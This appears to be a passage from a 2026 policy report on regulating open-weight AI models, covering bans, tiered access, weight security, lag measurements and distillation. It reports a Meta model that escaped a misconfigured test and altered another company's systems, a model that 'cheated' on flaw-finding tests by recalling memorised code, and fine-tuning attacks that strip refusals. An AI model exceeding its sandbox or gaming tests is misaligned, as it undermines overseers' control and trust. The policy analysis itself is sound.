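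MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for a similar rule on consumer protection grounds. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. Opponents reply that a ban would be useless because anyone could still download the weights. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a big company's cloud, and American law can reach both. He says a ban would push a dangerous model onto the dark web, where fewer people would find it, though determined criminals still would. He accepts that the law would not reach foreign hosts without help from other governments, above all China's.

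The best objection concerns time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed level of capability. Training the very best model costs more every year, so a government that wants to watch the frontier can watch the few companies able to pay. But once someone has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls tenfold each year:

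cost of matching a model after t years = original cost / 10^t

A model that took $1 billion to train would then cost $1 million to match three years later. The skill level at which a model could help a novice make smallpox stays fixed, so as training gets cheaper, a rule against the spread of such models has to cover more people each year. Toner imagines bomb makers needing less and less uranium, until inspectors have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land because soil contains traces of it. She thinks a serious attempt to stop the spread forever would fail and would also take away a great deal of people's freedom.

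Uranium has been easier to control than AI models. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but running an old model takes few of them.

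The red line is still worth having over a short period, despite Toner's objection. A rule that keeps American developers from publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills in 2027 is useful even if anyone could train such a model in 2030, provided that developers in other countries also withhold such models.

### Anthropic's limits without a ban

On July 27, 2026, three days after the open letter defending open weights, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as an attempt to defuse the fight. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

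He explained that he most fears an authoritarian government, most likely China's, building stronger models than the United States has and using them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes its weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that only the Chinese military ever sees. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will not behave as intended. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, but that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

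Amodei supports three measures instead. They would all help Anthropic commercially, though to different degrees.

| Measure | Fear it addresses | How Anthropic might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smuggling | Mainly the first | Chinese competitors would train weaker models |
| Stop large-scale distillation | Mainly the first | Fewer cheap competitors would copy its models |
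| Test all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed | The second | Competitors would face delays that it already accepts |

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports the accusation that Anthropic was trying to shield its closed-model business from competition. Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies and that he opposed one. This fairly answers the charge as his critics usually put it. However, The Decoder relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices were hurting both companies. The report may be consistent with his statement, since the restrictions could be limits on distillation rather than a ban, but it makes his public opposition to a ban less reassuring.

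Testing could give Anthropic the largest advantage. A closed model can pass a safety test with the help of filters that its developer runs and can repair, but an open model would have to be safe without them. The same test would therefore be harder for Anthropic's open-weight competitors to pass, because of a real difference in risk.

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes a sharper criticism. It argues that because Anthropic sells its models to American defense customers, the company must believe the capability is dangerous only in the wrong government's hands. The firm accepts that this may be good policy for the United States but says it "is not a safety argument". The criticism is correct about Amodei's first fear, which he describes as a lead rationale, but it does not affect the second, which applies to any country's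 models.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic complained that similar abilities were widely available elsewhere. The Next Web observes that the July letter used the same reasoning to defend open models, arguing that restricting a capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. Amodei can answer that he also opposes a ban. But if an American open model failed one of his tests while a Chinese model of equal ability was free to download, Anthropic's complaint from June would count against blocking the American model.

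Amodei responds that testing would have to be global to work, with China taking part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they endanger it too. Until it does, his third measure would mainly constrain developers in cooperating countries.

Amodei also left open what should happen to a model that fails. The blogger Scott Alexander calls Amodei's statement ambiguous in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so supporting only those without dangerous capabilities could soon mean opposing all the strong ones. Amodei prefers to decide based on tests, and he cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open weights safer. If methods like this fail, the limits he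 supports could keep the strongest open models off the market even without a ban.

### Stricter conditions for stronger models

Özcan and colleagues, of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, want to replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Developers could still publish most models freely. They would share frontier models that exceed a danger threshold but have clear scientific value only with researchers with verified credentials. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way, and hold their users to security standards. A wider group could experiment with these models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give users the weights.

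In the Transformer essay *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel restate the plan in three parts, which are stricter release conditions, safeguards that are hard to remove, and a society better prepared for misuse, for example through tighter screening of DNA orders. They also want the bodies that test AI to exchange information with specialists such as the chemical weapons watchdog's scientific advisers, who routinely assess how new technology affects the Chemical Weapons Convention.

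Safety advocates base their case for common standards on how developers now decide whether to release a model. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Its staff fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how much harm someone else could do with it. They concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available and published it. Özcan and colleagues find this approach sensible, but they object that the baseline shifts whenever another company releases a stronger model, and that nobody outside OpenAI checked the comparison. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since.

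They give a second example from 2025. Anthropic put its Opus 4 model under stronger protection because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an update of its R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been the less dangerous of the two, but outsiders could not tell without a shared test.

The plan is weakest for the most capable models. Giving weights to vetted researchers still creates copies that can leak. The commentator thezvi warns against repeating the release of Meta's first Llama model, when Meta sent download links to many people and the weights leaked. He prefers letting researchers inspect a model's internal workings on the developer's own machines, which reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't eliminate it. Above some level of capability, even this may be too risky. Özcan and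 colleagues admit that some models might never qualify for any form of safe openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

At that point their plan gives the same result as the single threshold. Below it, graduated release would let many more people use a model than a yes-or-no decision would. How many more depends on whether testers can tell which models belong at which step.

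### Buying time

Toner accepts that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, and that enough people would try. She also thinks the ability to mount them will spread whatever governments do. So she proposes using the delay before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast what attackers will be able to do and ends when the means are widely available:

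buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

If specialists see a capability coming a year before the first closed model has it, and open models follow six months after that model, defenders get an 18-month buffer. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or forecasting it earlier. Toner supports both. She approves of the usual pattern, in which companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents come later, and of trials in which companies measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

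The main concern then is how people use the time. To defend against hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other vital systems, funding new defensive software that uses the best models, and planning for recovery after a large attack. To defend against disease, she suggests screening buyers of synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring outbreaks better. She says she is not an expert in either field and means these only as examples.

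Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made the general argument for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They worry that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that these controls also block useful applications.

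On this view, governments and labs should protect weights because theft can end the buffer early. Theft ends it at once if a criminal posts the weights online, but not if a foreign intelligence service keeps its copy secret. So stopping criminals and careless insiders protects the buffer more than the most expensive defenses against states do, although those defenses may matter for other reasons.

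A shrinking lag threatens this strategy. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that open models have closed part of the gap with closed ones on hacking tasks since 2025. Earlier forecasts can make up for some of the lost time, but not if defense takes years, as Amodei expects it would against a virus weaponized with a model's help. Governments would then have to start well before anyone had built the model.

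Toner concedes much of this. Her plan might fail if several new threats arrived at once, if operators of vital systems proved unable to change their habits, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She argues that preparation is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access forever, but she does not promise that it will be enough. She also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

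### Safer American open models

In September 2026, Simon Hedlin accepted that open models are risky but argued that the United States should build more of them. People abroad will use open models whatever Washington does, so he wants more of those models to be American. Closed models cannot win over all of these users because open ones are often cheaper.

He thinks American developers are best placed to make open models safer. The United States has most of the world's computing capacity and much of the leading safety research. American researchers could look for ways to remove hacking and biological skills from a model and to add guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. They could then spread those methods by releasing models that use them, and share them with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

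Hedlin also expects American open models to help in negotiations with China. If both countries publish frontier models, they can accept the same limits. If only China does, an American proposal to limit open models would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) gives this argument some support. It considers cooperation on the safety of open models feasible even with little trust, but warns that either government might be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Chinese officials have reason to suspect any limit on open models, which they value partly because such models weaken the effect of American chip controls.

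MacCarthy proposes the opposite way to gain leverage. He wants models, including Chinese ones, to pass American safety tests before they can enter the American market, and he thinks the August exemption gave up an incentive for Beijing to cooperate.

Hedlin wants the government to commit in advance to paying for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Developers would get the money only on delivery, and the government would take no ownership. He thinks the commitment would have to reach tens of billions of dollars to change investors' minds. He also wants some agencies to prefer secure American open models to closed ones, and he suggests that closed labs sell competitors the right to distill their models.

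Licensing distillation would shrink Toner's buffer, the time between a closed model gaining a dangerous skill and an open one having it, because distillation is one of the fastest ways for a weaker developer to catch up. A larger problem, which the Manhattan Institute's proposal shares, is that a model strong enough to win users from Chinese ones may give criminals new abilities. His plan would justify publishing such a model only if its safeguards survived deliberate attempts to remove them, or if the developer had really deleted its dangerous skills. Both are still research problems.

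MacCarthy gives an example of how little a removable safeguard achieves. After someone had removed a Chinese open model's guardrails, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked it how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The instructions may not have worked, but safer American models would not have stopped the Chinese model from giving them.

### Does anyone oppose all open releases?

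Nobody discussed here opposes open models as such, but some advocates oppose every open release above a certain level of capability. Alexander wrote in August 2026 that most AI safety organizations had stayed quietly neutral, and that he knew of none that made a ban on open weights central to its work. He added that a few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they regarded this as an unfortunate side effect.

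The clearest opponent is thezvi, who wrote in July 2026 under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Anyone can remove the restrictions from published weights, so he thinks no safeguard can make a sufficiently advanced open model safe. He expects open models to match Mythos within about a year, and thinks society could then fix enough vulnerable software in time or put up with the damage. In the longer run, he fears governments would respond to very advanced open models with mass surveillance, so he thinks refusing to publish them would leave people freer.

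Even he accepts that someone can expect very powerful AI and still favor open models up to some threshold. He also concedes that the threshold for danger has turned out to be higher than he expected. Advocates who named a threshold too early have made this position look less credible than it may be.

Alexander expects open weights to become unsustainable too, but he argues against spending effort on a ban now. He thinks governments dislike preparing for disasters and overreact after them, so he would save political influence for dangers that give no warning, such as an AI that hides its intention to take over until it is ready. He expects criminals with open models to give plenty of warning, because their first attacks would do limited damage. He notes that the median death toll of the non-state biological attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice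 as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and he expects a panic and a ban after the first two deaths.

He acknowledges the main weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval between a small improvement and an enormous one. A ban passed after the first attack would also come too late for the model the attacker used. That might be tolerable after a wave of hacking, but much less so if the model could help someone start a pandemic.

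### Shared policies, different motives

Many of these advocates support the Action Plan's offer to help labs guard their weights, as do officials who mainly want to beat China or protect American companies. Whether the advocates should depends on what they gain and lose from the alliance.

The case for joining is that a limit on how fast data can leave a server stops a thief whatever the reason for installing it. Few voters or officials share the advocates' exact concerns, and a policy that needs everyone to agree on its purpose may never pass. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Toner said chip export controls won support because one of the few things American politicians could agree on was that China was bad. She said people backed measures that would hurt China without settling what those measures were for.

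But in her view the same vagueness left very little agreement on the controls' goal, and without a goal it is hard to tell whether a policy is working. Such a policy can also be loosened, as when the administration allowed sales of older chips to China over the protests of people who had supported the controls to keep China behind. Lab security could be loosened in the same way if officials decided that it was losing American companies too many customers.

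Advocates can also lose credibility when their public arguments differ from their real concerns. Toner thinks some advocates talk about terrorists in public because their real fear, an AI takeover, sounds strange. Listeners then hear a proposal for permanent control of everyone's computers and react badly. An advocate who repeats the government's arguments about China would have a similar problem when asked about an American model.

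That question nearly arose in August 2026. MacCarthy reports that a contractor had misconfigured a security test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, and the model had reached the open internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no sense in reviewing the first model but excusing the second because its weights would be public. The reported exemption would allow that. Wang, who helped draw the red line in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had by then moved to Meta to lead its AI work.

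A bill in Congress would make a similar exception. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut off their models on request. Nobody can shut off a model that people have downloaded, and thezvi finds that the bill avoids this problem by exempting open models. The bill would make closed models safer, but it would also give developers another reason to release their weights.

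Some observers expect the partners to stay united when the risks are serious. In the same newsletter, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks states will not let anyone publish models that pose certain risks, and Dave Kasten, who says the American security establishment would never let private individuals pose threats on the scale of a nation-state. The Manhattan Institute wants many more American open models, released only after independent risk evaluations. Amodei believes that support for testing the most capable models, open and closed, is "close to a consensus".

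Kasten is probably right that officials would act against a threat they could see. But they would need to see a dangerous open model before its publication, and under the reported exemption, nobody has to show it to them. Even if security officials fully agreed with safety advocates about the danger, they could still learn of the model only when it was released.

The alliance's value therefore depends on which of the five answers an advocate gives. Advocates who want to buy time benefit from secure weights even if the alliance later ends, because defenders gain time for as long as the best models stay closed. Advocates of a single threshold benefit much less, because a capability they helped guard in one lab could soon be free to download from another. The deterrence plan proposed by Hendrycks and his coauthors faces a further difficulty, because it assumes that rival states can see and disable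 each other's dangerous projects. Security strong enough to shut China out completely would serve officials who want a lasting American lead, but it could weaken that deterrence.

Advocates can still support lab security, which would keep out criminals, but these arguments are a reason not to stay quiet about open releases in exchange for it. They could give their own reasons for the security measures and ask for the June order's cyber threshold to apply to American open models before any developer has one that crosses it. Alexander would object that even this uses up goodwill that advocates will need for the danger of an AI takeover, and the companies that signed the July letter would certainly fight it. But companies would resist less at that stage than once one of them has such a model ready to publish, when the same request would mean giving up a product.

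## How much time secured weights buy

Guarding a model's weights stops being useful once anyone can download an equally capable model. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore limits how long weight security can help defenders prepare or help a government stay ahead of China. Most measurements from 2026 put the lag at three to seven months, but they measure different things, and several probably understate it.

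### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 its researchers used the index to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from January 1 to May 28. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

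Index scores are estimates, so the researchers recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when the researchers required the open model to have the higher score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.45 the previous November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test.

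Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed labs also hold back some of their most capable models, so those models do not appear in the index.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. But people who test Chinese models privately often run them through outside hosting companies to protect their data, and a host's version may perform worse than the original, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

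All these methods measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stood at 60, and nobody could know when an open model would reach that score.

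### The lag in hacking

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of the lag in hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute ran two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work a technically minded beginner could do to work for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

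The second was a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence. A model can also stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the test doesn't show which.

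AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

The institute warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the result. It said the result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

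### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

In late July it still looked as though open models might take a while to repeat the April jump. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the two governments tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench. This Carnegie Mellon University benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. The last step is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The best American closed models, with their safeguards switched off, reached this step on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 never reached it, although it beat GLM-5.2 on the benchmark as a whole.

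Three weeks later, on August 14, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

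Anthropic tested the published model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. Kumari also reports that on Anthropic's own benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed completely. These results needed an outside check because Anthropic competes with Zhipu for customers and wants the government to test models like this one.

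CAISI had already estimated on September 17 that GLM-5.3, which it called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, was about four months behind the American frontier. The comparison included American models available only to vetted users. Fasano and colleagues said their findings broadly matched CAISI's.

A model can match Mythos Preview and still trail the frontier, though. Mythos Preview dates from April, and the best American models that the two governments tested in July reached the last step of ExploitBench far more often than 56 times in 410. The tests may have used different settings, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

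Two later measurements are less favorable to GLM-5.3. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the model scores as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to October 16.

The security company Irregular then put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

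Irregular also asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous, so scores on such tests can overstate how well a model would find flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models draw on remembered code too, so the result doesn't show that the test overstates open models' ability more than closed models'.

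| Measurement | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
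| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The foreword to the November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China says Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. That fits CAISI's estimate but not Epoch AI's, although both estimates are for the same model. Nobody has published a comparable figure for help with biological weapons, where a public model could be most dangerous.

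### Theft, lag and American releases

A simple calculation shows how the lag, theft and American open releases interact. Suppose an American company finishes a closed model with a new ability. Let L be the months until a foreign developer publishes an open model that matches it, T the months until a foreign state steals the weights if security is weak, and R the months until an American developer publishes an equal model. Then:

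public gets the ability after min(L, R)

thief state gets it after min(T, L, R)

If security is good enough to stop the theft, the state has to wait as long as everyone else. The time that security buys is the difference:

months bought = min(L, R) − min(T, L, R)

| L | T | R | State's wait, weak security | State's wait, good security | Months bought | Public's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
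| 6 | 1 | No release | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | No release | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | No release | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If foreign open models lag the frontier by six months and a state could steal frontier weights after one, good security delays that state by five months. If an American developer releases the weights of an equally capable model after three months, security delays the state by only two months, and the public gets the capability three months earlier. An American release after six months or more doesn't shorten the delay, because an equally capable foreign open model is already available by then.

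So far, American openness has probably done little harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, while an Alibaba open model released eleven days earlier scored about 146. The margins of error overlap, but the American release seems to have given the public no general ability it didn't already have.

The administration wants to change that by making the world prefer American open models. If they win by being more capable, R has to be smaller than L. An American open model that reaches an ability two months before any Chinese one gives it to everyone two months earlier, which cuts two months from the delay that weight security provides. American developers could avoid this by competing on price, reliability or trust instead, or by leading only in abilities that are not dangerous.

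The public's waiting time does not depend on T, so stopping foreign spies who would keep their copy secret does less for Toner's adaptation buffer than stopping thieves who would post the weights online. The Action Plan offers companies help against hackers and insiders in general, so it covers both kinds of theft.

The calculation leaves out several things, and most of them make weight security more valuable. A state that breaks into a lab may also learn how the lab trains its models, which would help it build later models faster. If it can steal every new model a month after it is finished, it stays one month behind, instead of the four to seven months it would trail by waiting for open models. Labs also finish models some time before releasing them, and a thief can steal them during that time, but the measured lags mostly start from the release date.

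L and T are also not independent. China is the most likely thief and home to most leading open models, so stolen weights could help a Chinese company publish a strong model sooner. The public's wait would then depend on security after all.

The calculation also treats an ability as something a model has or lacks. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks, but only in about 12 percent of its attempts on one benchmark. A state with plenty of chips can make more attempts than a criminal with a small budget. L may also differ between abilities, so a government can't infer from a six-month lag in hacking how long it has before open models can help someone make a virus.

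### Distillation

Even perfect weight security leaves a company open to distillation, because its customers receive the model's answers. A distiller sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers, so it still needs a decent starting model, chips and engineers. To stop distillation, the company can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of prompts, check who its customers are, or restrict access to a small group.

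The US government says Chinese developers have done this on a large scale. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, described "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". In July, Kratsios made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and Amodei called for an end to large-scale distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote in November that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers harvesting the outputs of American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

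The public cannot check most of this evidence. The AI companies are in a good position to detect distillation, since they can see the accounts and prompts, but they also compete with the developers they accuse. The evidence that the campaigns happened is stronger than the evidence of how much they contributed to Chinese progress.

The April memorandum said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear to match it on some benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a blog post by security researchers, argues that this is no longer always true. GLM-5.1, which Zhipu allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on the researchers' private test. The test requires a model to find and exploit real flaws that the researchers had discovered, including one that let them take over accounts at a major American bank.

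If this result holds up, it is bad news for labs that hope distilled models will stay inferior. But it does not show that distillation explains the model's performance. A model that outperforms the one it was distilled from has probably learned from other sources too, so Zhipu may have improved it with its own training.

GLM-5.3 raises a similar doubt. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so Zhipu could not simply have bought its answers, yet GLM-5.3 matched it on ExploitBench within about five months. Someone may have passed outputs on, and unauthorized access was reported in April. Zhipu may also have learned from weaker Claude models that were on sale. But developers can probably reach this level of hacking ability without access to the model they are trying to match.

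The measured lags used in the calculation above already reflect any help Chinese labs have had from distillation. Suppose ending distillation would lengthen the lag from six months to nine. Weight security would then delay a thief by eight months instead of five, and the public would wait three months longer. If Chinese labs would have progressed almost as fast without distillation, stopping it would change little.

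#### Whether distillation is theft

The congressional committees call the harvested outputs "stolen intelligence". The word "stolen" is most justified where a developer used false identities to get around a company's rules, because the company offered its answers to customers on certain conditions and the developer lied to get them.

The case against treating distillation as theft is that the company sent the answers willingly, usually in return for payment, and still has its model. A thief who takes weights has broken into a computer system to get something that was never for sale. Distillation looks more like a breach of contract, combined with fraud if the customer lied about who it was. The answers would also be hard to treat as trade secrets, because the company sells them.

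If the goal is nonproliferation, what distillation is called matters little, because a model distilled with the owner's permission would be just as dangerous. Hedlin's proposal that closed labs sell distillation rights would settle the property complaint but would not reduce the danger. Open release also makes distillation easier. A developer with a model's weights can run as many prompts as its chips allow, without an account that anyone can block. It can also record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which teaches a new model more than the finished text does.

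### What the lag does to the marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open models argue that restricting an American release achieves little if an equally capable model is already available or soon will be. In terms of the calculation, a release adds this much exposure:

extra months of public access = max(0, L − R)

The measurements partly support this argument, because they suggest that an American release would usually make a dangerous ability public months sooner, not years. Since late August 2026, an American open model with the hacking skills of GLM-5.3 and no other dangerous skills would have added almost no danger. A government that thinks an ability will be public within half a year anyway may reasonably decide that banning American releases would do more harm than good. Its tolerance of American open models that trail the Chinese ones is therefore weak evidence that it cares mainly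 about market share. It would be much stronger evidence if the government tolerated an American open model that would be the first to reach a dangerous level.

But the argument depends on knowing what the existing models can do. If open models have learned to score well on public benchmarks without the matching ability, an American model with the same score as a Chinese one may be considerably more dangerous. Regulators would then approve it in the mistaken belief that it added no danger. Irregular's finding about remembered code is a reason to compare models on new, private tests.

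A few months can also matter a great deal. Anthropic gave trusted partners access to Mythos Preview from April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each month cut from such a period leaves more flaws for attackers to find first. A published fix can also help attackers until users install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each.

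The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides on whether open models help defenders enough to make up for this. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports the critic's point when many users are slow to update. Delangue's point is stronger when one company runs the software and can fix it for everyone at once.

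An ability that is already public can still do a lot of harm. The House committees cite press reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks were evidently not ready for the tools already in circulation, so it would be a mistake to assume that the next model is safe to release because it is no more capable than those tools, even if another open model of equal strength might have added little to what that attacker could do.

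The marginal-risk argument also makes weight security harder to justify. If open models will match a closed one in four months, publishing an equal American model early does limited damage, but a thief gains at most four months by stealing the closed model's weights. Someone who thinks those months are worth defending the weights against a foreign state can't easily dismiss them when an American company wants to publish an equal model early.

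## Whether testing can make an open release safe

The marginal-risk argument depends on someone knowing how dangerous a model is before its developer publishes it. If a government could learn this by testing, it could promote open models in general and hold back only the dangerous ones.

### Testing the version an attacker would use

Developers of open models have usually reported how often their models refuse harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, points out that this describes only the released version. Anyone who downloads an open model can alter it, so a high refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

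In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. For every model, at least one kind made it answer harmful requests while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. They also cite a review of earlier defenses, whose inventors often claimed that they could withstand thousands of steps of further training (a step is one small update to the weights). Outside testers broke even the best of these defenses within several hundred steps.

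Further training can cheaply remove a model's refusals to use knowledge it already has. It can also teach the model something new, which usually costs more. Testers have to allow for both before a release, and decide how much money, skill and data to assume an attacker has.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

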